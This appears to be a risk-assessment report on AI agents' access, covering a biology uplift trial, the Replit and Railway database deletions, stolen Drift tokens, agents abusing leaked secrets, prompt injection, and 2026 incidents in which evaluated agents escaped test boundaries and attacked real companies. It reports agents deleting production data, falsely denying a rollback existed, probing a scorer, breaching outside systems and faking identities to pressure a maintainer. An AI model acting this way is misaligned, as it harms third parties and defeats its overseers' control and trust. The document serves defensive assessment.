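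The conclusion that control is fairly easy depends on how external the limits are. The refund assistant's spending cap is external only because the payment company enforces it, and the shop's documentation might use the same words to describe a cap that the assistant could edit. A strong enough model may also find a way past a limit that everyone thought was external, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. The 5% chance in the example shows how much loss even a small gap in a limit can cause. Limiting access easily removes most of the expected loss, but removing the rest may be very hard.

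### How capability gets around limits on access

A capable model can get past a limit by technical means, such as finding an unpatched flaw or an overlooked credential, or by influencing people. Stix and colleagues consider it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade or compel people to grant them more access, or will get past limits in ways nobody can currently foresee. They recommend allowing for this forecast when deciding what access to give.

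Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical about persuasion, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Even if they are right, an AI might still persuade people to give it more access. An engineer who gives the refund assistant a new permission probably believes that it will help the shop, so nobody has to persuade the engineer to act against their own interest. The assistant also doesn't have to outperform a trained human. Ordinary fraudsters regularly talk employees into handing over passwords, and a system that was only as good could make many more attempts.

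The most common route is probably that people give capable systems more access because the systems are more useful with it. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to encourage this, including in settings where a failure would be severe, and they regard that pressure as one of the two main long-term challenges for their own approach. A capability gain can therefore increase coupling without any action by the model.

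Suppose the stronger model makes a tenth as many mistakes with refunds, so the shop raises the cap from $200 to $2,000 for convenience. At the same speed and response time, a faulty run now costs $600,000 instead of $60,000. If *q* stays the same, the higher cap cancels the safety gain from fewer errors, and the expected loss is unchanged.

This makes it hard to say how much of a real loss to attribute to capability and how much to coupling. If the faulty run happened, an investigator could reasonably blame the $2,000 cap, but the shop raised the cap because the model was good. An assessor evaluating a new model should therefore also estimate what access people will want to give it a year later.

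### Harm through a reader

Limits on a model's tools don't stop a person from reading the model's explanation of how to carry out an attack and acting on it. In this case *q* depends on how much the explanation helps, and *L* depends on what the reader can do. The developer can't revoke the reader's access to a laboratory the way the shop can revoke a token.

Biology is the most prominent worry of this kind, because models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area, each with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, to use either the internet only (76 people) or the internet plus AI models (77 people). The models were the leading ones from Anthropic,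 Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type that isn't known to cause disease. The scorers didn't know which group a sample came from.

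Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). This is surprising given how well the models scored on written tests, but the numbers are small. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to the models might therefore have cut a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

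Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, according to the formula for comparing two success rates. That is roughly four times as many as took part. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and these beginners, but it can't rule out a doubling.

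The partial results favour the AI group. It had a higher success rate at growing cells, 68.8% compared with 55.3%, and finished that task about six days sooner on average. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less confidence than one planned in advance, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

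The participants' experience suggests why strong models helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that beginners have trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a written answer can't show how to handle cells the way a video can. Participants who used the models more weren't more successful at growing cells. These results fit the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that benchmark scores are a poor guide to real-world effects.

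The trial does not set an upper limit on the danger, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Newer biology-specific models also make fewer errors with sequences and protocols, as Hong and colleagues point out. The participants were beginners working alone for eight weeks, so the results are weak evidence of what a trained biologist or a team working for a year could do. However, the trial was easier than starting from nothing, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks.

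The trial gives a rough estimate of how much access to a model changes a beginner's *q* in the expected-loss formula. If the pooled estimate of 1.42 also held for the whole process of building a dangerous virus, access to a model would raise the expected loss from each attempt by 42%. That increase would be very serious if the potential loss were an epidemic, though tolerable if it were small. A developer whose model only produces text has few connections to remove, so its main options are to limit what the model knows, what it will answer and who can use it.

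## Checking the estimate against incidents in which access had been granted

An assessor can use incidents to check the inputs of an expected-loss estimate, especially the loss per occurrence and the fraction that the organisation can recover. In each of the four cases below, an AI system or an intruder used valid credentials to do the damage. Two are mistakes by coding agents and two are thefts. For each, the assessor needs to know what capability the harm required, which credential made it possible, how far the damage went and what limited it.

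### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit's coding agent builds and runs whole applications from a user's written instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with it. SaaStr reports that the agent then deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent had run destructive commands in response to queries that returned nothing.

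The platform had given this agent access to the database for its ordinary work, so it didn't need to find a stray key. Lemkin's previews used the same database that held the live data, although he had assumed they used a separate one. Replit confirmed in an announcement, reproduced by PulseAugur, that its apps had until then used a single database for both. The agent's permission to change test data therefore also allowed it to destroy live data. Emptying a database takes so little skill that almost any coding model could have done it. According to The Stack, this agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

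Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, by SaaStr's count, given eleven warnings in capital letters. Nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes, and Neon, the database company behind the feature, had described how it restores code and data together. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a user could restore a whole project with one click. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he also said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation.

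Lemkin got his data back, but SaaStr says the agent's answer nearly prevented it. The recoverable fraction of the loss was close to 1 in principle, but recovery depended on somebody knowing that the restore function existed. An assessor should check that the people who would respond to a deletion know how to restore the data without asking the agent.

The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for a project built so quickly, and notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The case is therefore better evidence about the shared database, which Replit acknowledged, than about why the model acted as it did. Replit has since separated the two databases, and its current documentation says the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

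### The Railway deletion, April 2026

The second deletion is closer to the case of the invented shop's forgotten token. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on 24 April 2026. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway.

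It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation on the account. A single request deleted the volume holding PocketOS's production data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the token and the request. He adds that a deletion made through Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, during which the user could undo it, whereas the API, the route programs used, deleted the volume at once. An inventory entry reading "deletions have a 48-hour delay" would therefore have been accurate for the dashboard but no help in estimating what the agent could do.

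Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how narrow the token could have been. Crane writes that Railway didn't offer scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, along with a separate system of granular permissions for outside apps. He says that Crane's token had the widest scope, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Even a project token created to change a live project's domains might have been able to delete that project's volumes. A project token restricts where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't say that it restricts which operations the holder can perform.

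Their accounts of the backups also differ, but are compatible. Crane quotes a line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and says the latest backup he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The token gave access to the backups that PocketOS could see and control, but not to the disaster backups. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports, and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

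Crane couldn't have counted on this, because more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Anyone making an honest estimate the day before would have assumed the loss of three months of data.

The missing data caused losses before it was fully recovered. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. An estimate that subtracts recoverable data should still include the harm caused by its absence until the restore is finished.

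Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules against destructive commands. Crane presents this as a confession, but a model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text and may not describe the action's cause. If the explanation is right, capability mattered here too, because a model that checked which environment the volume belonged to would have avoided the mistake. Crane stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship model. A still better model might make such errors less often, but a token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented this deletion whatever the model did.

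### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Nobody was trying to harm Lemkin or Crane. An outside attacker may be able to use an agent's access without stealing its credentials, by planting instructions in something the agent will read. This is called prompt injection.

Prompt injection works because a model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, and training can teach the model to treat a document only as information, but the model may still follow a sentence in a document that looks like an instruction.

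Planted text endangers private data when an agent can read text that strangers can write, read confidential information, and send information out. The invented refund assistant has all three kinds of access, so a malicious ticket could make it email one customer's record to another, as in the risk register entry. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, but planted text could still lead to other harm. For example, an agent that can delete files can do damage without being able to send information out.

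Security engineers call this a confused-deputy problem. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could choose where it saved some of its output, and one user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler then overwrote the file, which the user had no permission to change.

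In the shop example, the customer corresponds to the user and the assistant to the compiler. The database and the email system check only the assistant's permissions, so both requests succeed and the data goes to the wrong person. As with Goel's assistant that fetched code repositories for any employee, the database could reject the request only if it carried the authority of the person who asked.

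An attack of this kind changes how an assessor should estimate the chance that a task goes wrong. Accidental errors occur at some average rate over ordinary tickets, but an attacker can write the tickets, see what happens and try again. Suppose, for illustration, that each hostile ticket independently has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who sends 100 tickets then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. A low failure rate on a test set of hostile tickets is therefore less reassuring than the same rate for accidental errors, unless something limits the number of attempts.

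Greater capability could raise or lower the rate. A better model may recognise more planted instructions, but it may also be able to carry out more complicated ones.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift, August 2025

In the largest of the four cases, the model behind the product took no action. The product was Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It is owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Drift needs connections to a company's other systems to be useful, and CyberScoop reports that it offered integrations with 58 third-party tools, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For these connections, Drift held OAuth tokens that let it act on a company's account without the company's password.

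Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the tokens for Drift customers' integrations.

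The theft of customer data followed, lasting from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder counted the records in each company's Salesforce account and exported large volumes of them. Because the tokens were valid, the intruder could do this with ordinary scripting software and did not need to hack Salesforce. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the exports began and perhaps after the intruder had finished.

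The damage could spread further because people write credentials in places that aren't meant to hold them. Larsen and colleagues think collecting credentials was the main purpose of the campaign, and they saw the intruder search the stolen data for passwords and AWS keys. SOCRadar reports that the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the notes of support cases. In a reach graph, each token is a "can obtain" edge from a customer-service record to another system. A company that had listed Drift as "reads support cases" would have described Drift's direct reach correctly but missed most of the danger.

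Some boundaries limited the intruder's access. The intruder also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but only those that somebody had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same companies. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main product, which ran separately from Drift.

Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts, told The Record that his team knew of at least 700 victims of the token theft. Salesloft gave no number, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed an impact by September 2025. The figure of 700 is a credible minimum because it comes from the people who investigated, but it does not measure how much each organisation lost.

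The harm required a competent human intruder and almost no capability from any model. The incident is good evidence that companies should count an AI product's stored access tokens as part of its risk, even if the model only answers questions. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because a calendar app holding the same tokens would have been equally dangerous.

### From a leaked secret to a cloud vault in five minutes

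By late 2026, agents could do some of the intruder's work. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework that gives security-testing tools to a language model. Their agents searched GitHub for application secrets, the credentials a program uses to log in as itself, and then used those secrets inside the organisations that owned them.

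*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the best-known case. An agent found a secret left in public code and used it to log in to Microsoft's identity service as the application the secret belonged to. Five minutes after starting its search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for passwords and keys. When a batch of its requests failed for a technical reason, it succeeded with a corrected version about 28 seconds later.

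Help Net Security says this correction needed no human help. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) is more cautious, describing the sequences as consistent with adaptive problem-solving and as indications of how the agents behaved. It also stresses that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, and that what an intruder can reach depends on the compromised application's permissions.

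The FBI published an alert about ARTEX a few days after Microsoft's report. According to Help Net Security, the FBI said that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* dates the alert to 13 November and says that it concerned campaigns against South Korean financial institutions and organisations in other sectors. The three-hour figure isn't directly comparable with the five-minute one, because the FBI was timing a different part of the attack, but it is a reason not to treat five minutes as typical.

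The five-minute figure also does not support Help Net Security's claim that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed, because it is measured from when the agent began searching. The secret might have been public for a year by then, and an earlier thief might have missed it or used it unnoticed. The case does show how little time defenders may have once an attack has started. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical security team that meets its target of acknowledging every alert within five minutes, and points out that the data may be gone before an analyst begins to investigate.

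Halving the response time would halve the refund assistant's loss from wrong refunds, but it helps much less when most of the loss comes in the first few minutes of an attack. The loss then depends mainly on limits set beforehand, such as what the application was permitted to read.

A skilled person with the same secret could also have emptied the vault. The agent added speed and, presumably, a cost low enough for its operators to try many more targets. Help Net Security describes a test in which researchers at GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository. An ARTEX agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, including runs whose instructions never mentioned credentials. It used general-purpose tools and had no specialised secret scanner. The model then declined to use the credentials, so the test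 measured its ability to find them and, incidentally, its tendency not to use them, which can limit the harm.

Attacks without a leaked credential depend much more on capability. Eurasia Review reports that Amazon described a campaign against universities in East Asia in which some long attempts failed, while in another case the attackers found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

### The four cases compared

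| | Capability needed | Credential that mattered | How far the damage went | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Very little: running a database command | The agent's normal access to a database shared by testing and live use | About 2,400 records in one app | A rollback, which the agent wrongly said didn't exist |
| Railway | Modest: finding a token and writing one request | A domain-management token valid for the whole account | One company's live data, with disruption for its customers | Off-site backups outside the token's reach |
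| Salesloft Drift | None from the model; a competent human intruder | Stored tokens for customers' integrations | At least 700 organisations, plus any systems whose keys were in the stolen data | Revocation after twelve days, and separation from other systems |
| Microsoft's case | Moderate: searching, logging in and correcting failed requests | An application secret in public code | Data from a cloud vault | The application's permissions |

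Both deletions turned out to be almost fully recoverable, but nobody can make stolen data secret again. An assessor who relied only on the deletions would set the recoverable fraction far too high for a system that mainly reads data.

The table includes only cases of valid access, so it is unsurprising that none of them required a highly capable model. It therefore does not show that coupling usually matters more than capability. Incidents in which agents broke out of a test environment would give a different impression.

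### Which incidents become public

Copying a database is harder to notice than deleting it, because the original still works. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that sent a file of production passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. The account comes from NordLayer, which sells the monitoring product that caught the leak and so has an interest in such stories. Still, a company without monitoring would probably never have known. Companies often don't disclose even the incidents they know about. If Google's figure for Drift is right, the 22 companies that had confirmed an impact were about 3% of the victims.

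The public record also depends on who is posting. Lemkin was already writing about his project every day, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes the case, citing press articles such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Crane reached Railway's chief executive on social media within ten minutes. denseflux, a user on Railway's cheapest plan, wrote in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that Railway's own agent had connected a new program to a live database, which overwrote it. denseflux got an automated reply that Railway doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions like this". The losses were of different kinds, so publicity may not explain the difference in response, but famous cases could easily make recovery look more likely than it is.

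Some reports are false alarms. Another Railway user, danniel-porto, posted *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* believing that the agent had erased everything. Railway replied that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so they had never taken effect.

The most serious gap is that nobody counts the uses that went well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 of 100 public incidents involved agents with broad credentials. That same record would mean those agents fail as often as the others if 90% of all agents have broad credentials, but 81 times as often if only 10% do. Counting attack tools doesn't fill this gap. GitGuardian catalogued roughly 45 agentic attack frameworks, but as Eurasia Review says of similar counts, the number of visible tools is a poor guide to how many organisations suffered a loss.

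Public incidents can therefore show that a path to harm is real and how large the loss can be, but not how likely a task is to go wrong. To estimate that, an operator needs its own records, including those of uneventful tasks and requests blocked by a limit. The invented shop could count how often its payment company turned down a refund above $200. Each refusal is an error that lost no money, and such errors will usually far outnumber publicly reported incidents.

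## Checking for access that nobody meant to grant

An operator's records cover only the access the operator knows about. The reach graph, the capability tests and the expected loss all start from a declared boundary, the set of connections the operator says a system has. The actual boundary is what the system can reach in practice. If the declared boundary omits a route to the internet, every later figure omits it too, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

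In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. All three routinely test models for dangerous abilities. A company with less experience should not assume that it knows any better what its own agents can reach.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software flaws. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI intended each agent to work in an isolated environment with no direct internet access and to fetch any software packages it needed from a shared internal service. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol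 played a smaller part.

The shared service turned out to connect the agents to one another and to the internet. Once outside the intended environment, they found credentials that people had accidentally published, and between 11 and 13 July they got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also used an account at another company and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

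METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

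Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

In both reports, the agents attacked a real company for the sake of a test score, but the reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check. METR read raw transcripts that OpenAI's public account only summarises, though it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

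### Anthropic's evaluations with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, the model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems, affecting three organisations in all.

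Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment belonged to Irregular, the testing firm, and its machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most serious of the three incidents, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and extracted credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000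 targets and compromised one company's application.

In these incidents, the false declaration that misled the people running the test was also in the prompt, where it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

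Anthropic's count has since risen. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological review of the year's incidents published in November, list four.

### The AI Security Institute's live-internet runs

AISI understood how the network was set up. It had deliberately left internet access on and had isolated the agents from its own systems, which none of them tried to break into. But agents went beyond the scope of the task, which AISI had expected them to respect without any technical barrier or explicit instruction.

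AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent built on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to the technical paper as reproduced by Willison (2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

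All these agents were taking hacking tests, but Lemieux and Abouzeid also describe such behaviour outside them. They report that agents probed government data services after ordinary retrieval had failed, and that an independent laboratory found agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks looking for vulnerabilities in public data providers as early as March. An operator would probably have declared those agents' access as "reads public data". Lemieux and Abouzeid give no rate for this behaviour, so their evidence shows only that it can occur without a hacking assignment.

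They also identify a pattern across the cases, using an idea from the sociologist Robert Merton. An agent has a goal, finds the permitted route to it blocked, and devises its own. An assessor can look for blocked routes in advance.

### How long discovery took

| | First known contact with outside systems | When the operator made the connection | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
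| OpenAI | By 26 May; Hugging Face attack from 11 July | 20 July | 55 days from the first contact, 9 from the attack | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | Roughly three to four months | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | A general security alert about traffic through Tor, an anonymity network |

OpenAI staff saw warning signs during the 55 days. An internal team observed disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. They rebuilt it and restricted its use. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.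 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' messages or grasp their significance.

The victims were no more reliable at giving warning. Hugging Face did notice, and published its account four days before OpenAI made the connection, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. AISI's three days were also partly due to luck, because the agent happened to use a network that security software checks for, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran.

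An assessor who assumes that people will respond within ten hours, as in the refund example, should ask what evidence supports that assumption. Anthropic would have had no reason to assume that a response would take three months.

### What 10 runs in 122 support

AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small proportions, would be 4.5% to 14.4%. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so dividing 19 by 122, which gives nearly 16%, would not produce a meaningful rate.

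The overall rate also mixes very different models. AISI attributes two actions, both in a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol and all the others to Mythos 5, which gives this breakdown:

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
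| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% rate depends as much on which models AISI chose as on how any one of them behaved. If AISI had used Mythos 5 in every run, and it had behaved the same way, the rate would have been about 21%.

The intervals are also too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. As an invented example, if the runs fell into groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the 122 runs would give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 22%.

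Even a precise rate would apply only to conditions like AISI's. The agents had a hard security challenge and open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' safety classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible within its scope, although some agents overstepped in runs without that mistake. A deployed assistant usually faces none of these conditions.

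Anthropic's review gives some idea of how much the conditions matter. Its rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of evaluation, whereas every AISI run had a live connection and a difficult target. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Claude models behaved 1,900 times better for Anthropic.

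In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI estimated the safeguards' effect more directly by rerunning ExploitGym with its coding product's system prompt and harness. It found that the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the level with a plain research prompt. OpenAI has an interest in this result and nobody else has reported checking it, but a large effect is plausible. If AISI's rate fell a hundredfold, it would be about one run in 1,220. A company running thousands of agents on comparable tasks would still have to plan for that, though few companies have such tasks. Neither number should be used in the refund assistant's error rate, which has to come from tickets.

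### Were these configuration errors?

These incidents can be read as ordinary configuration errors, in which somebody left a connection open and software used it. Anthropic leans toward this reading, describing its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. Its models got in with basic techniques that simple attack scripts have used for decades, such as trying weak passwords. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, makes a similar point about AISI. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

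The other reading, that the gaps were small and the models' capability made them serious, fits the OpenAI case much better. A conventional program with access to a package service would only have downloaded packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, shared what they learned, and reached another company's production systems. The strongest evidence comes from early July, when OpenAI found a compromise and closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of restarting. If the problem had been one misconfigured setting, correcting it would have stopped them.

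The AISI runs allow a rough comparison of models with the same internet access. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent. Open internet access became dangerous as the models changed, and AISI admits that it had judged this access acceptable for earlier generations and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

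However, a difference between models may come from propensity rather than capability. In AISI's November follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this on the attack against the open-source project. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was live. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the situation.

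With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section prohibiting the attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Opus 5.5, possibly because its reasoning more often mentioned that the situation might be an alignment test.

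This weakens the idea that the models attacked only because someone had misinformed them. Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The experiment is also biased, because it placed every model in the middle of an attack, and models may be more willing to continue an attack than to start one. AISI was also investigating its own incident, in collaboration with Anthropic, and METR has not yet completed an independent review.

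Configuration explains most of what happened at Anthropic, where the models were using basic techniques and a closed connection would have stopped them. It explains much less of what happened at OpenAI. The next model may find and use a gap that last year's model ignored, so assessors need to repeat the boundary check when the model changes, even if the network has stayed the same.

### What to verify independently

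The assessor should test outbound routes from inside the environment, using the same account as the agent, because a configuration file shows only what somebody intended. The simplest test is to try to contact an outside server the assessor controls. If Anthropic or Irregular had done this on the affected machines, they would have found the open connection in minutes. This test would not have been enough at OpenAI, where direct connections were blocked and the way out was through a shared service. So the assessor also needs to list every service the environment can contact, and find out what each of those can contact in turn. In the reach graph, such a service is another identity whose access the agent might obtain.

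A failed attempt to get out of an agent's environment is only weak evidence that no route exists, especially if the person trying is less capable than the agent. OpenAI now plans to have its own models search its research environments for weaknesses. This is sensible as long as the searching model is at least as capable as the model being tested and the search runs behind barriers that don't depend on the boundary it is testing.

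An assessor should search credentials in a similar way, looking for keys that several systems share as well as forgotten ones. OpenAI had given many separate workloads the same credential for the package service, which let supposedly isolated agents leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. The assessor should also search public code and datasets for the organisation's own credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found 14 working user credentials in a single public dataset, and no inventory of OpenAI's environment would have listed them.

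If another company hosts the test, the operator and the host should each state in writing whether the machines have internet access, and the assessor should then test for access regardless of their answers. In Anthropic's case, each company could have assumed that the other had dealt with internet access. Any invented company name or web address in the scenario should lead to a machine inside the test or to nothing. Somebody should also confirm that the task can be done by the intended route and that the agent has a permitted way to give up. For the refund assistant, the way to give up could be a button that passes an unsolvable ticket to a human.

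Finally, the assessor can check whether anyone would notice a violation by staging a harmless one, such as connecting to a forbidden address or using a dummy credential, and timing how long it takes for somebody to stop the system. The test has to continue until the system stops, because OpenAI's June alert reached the right people and the run still continued. OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. A staged violation would test that claim, which OpenAI made in hindsight.

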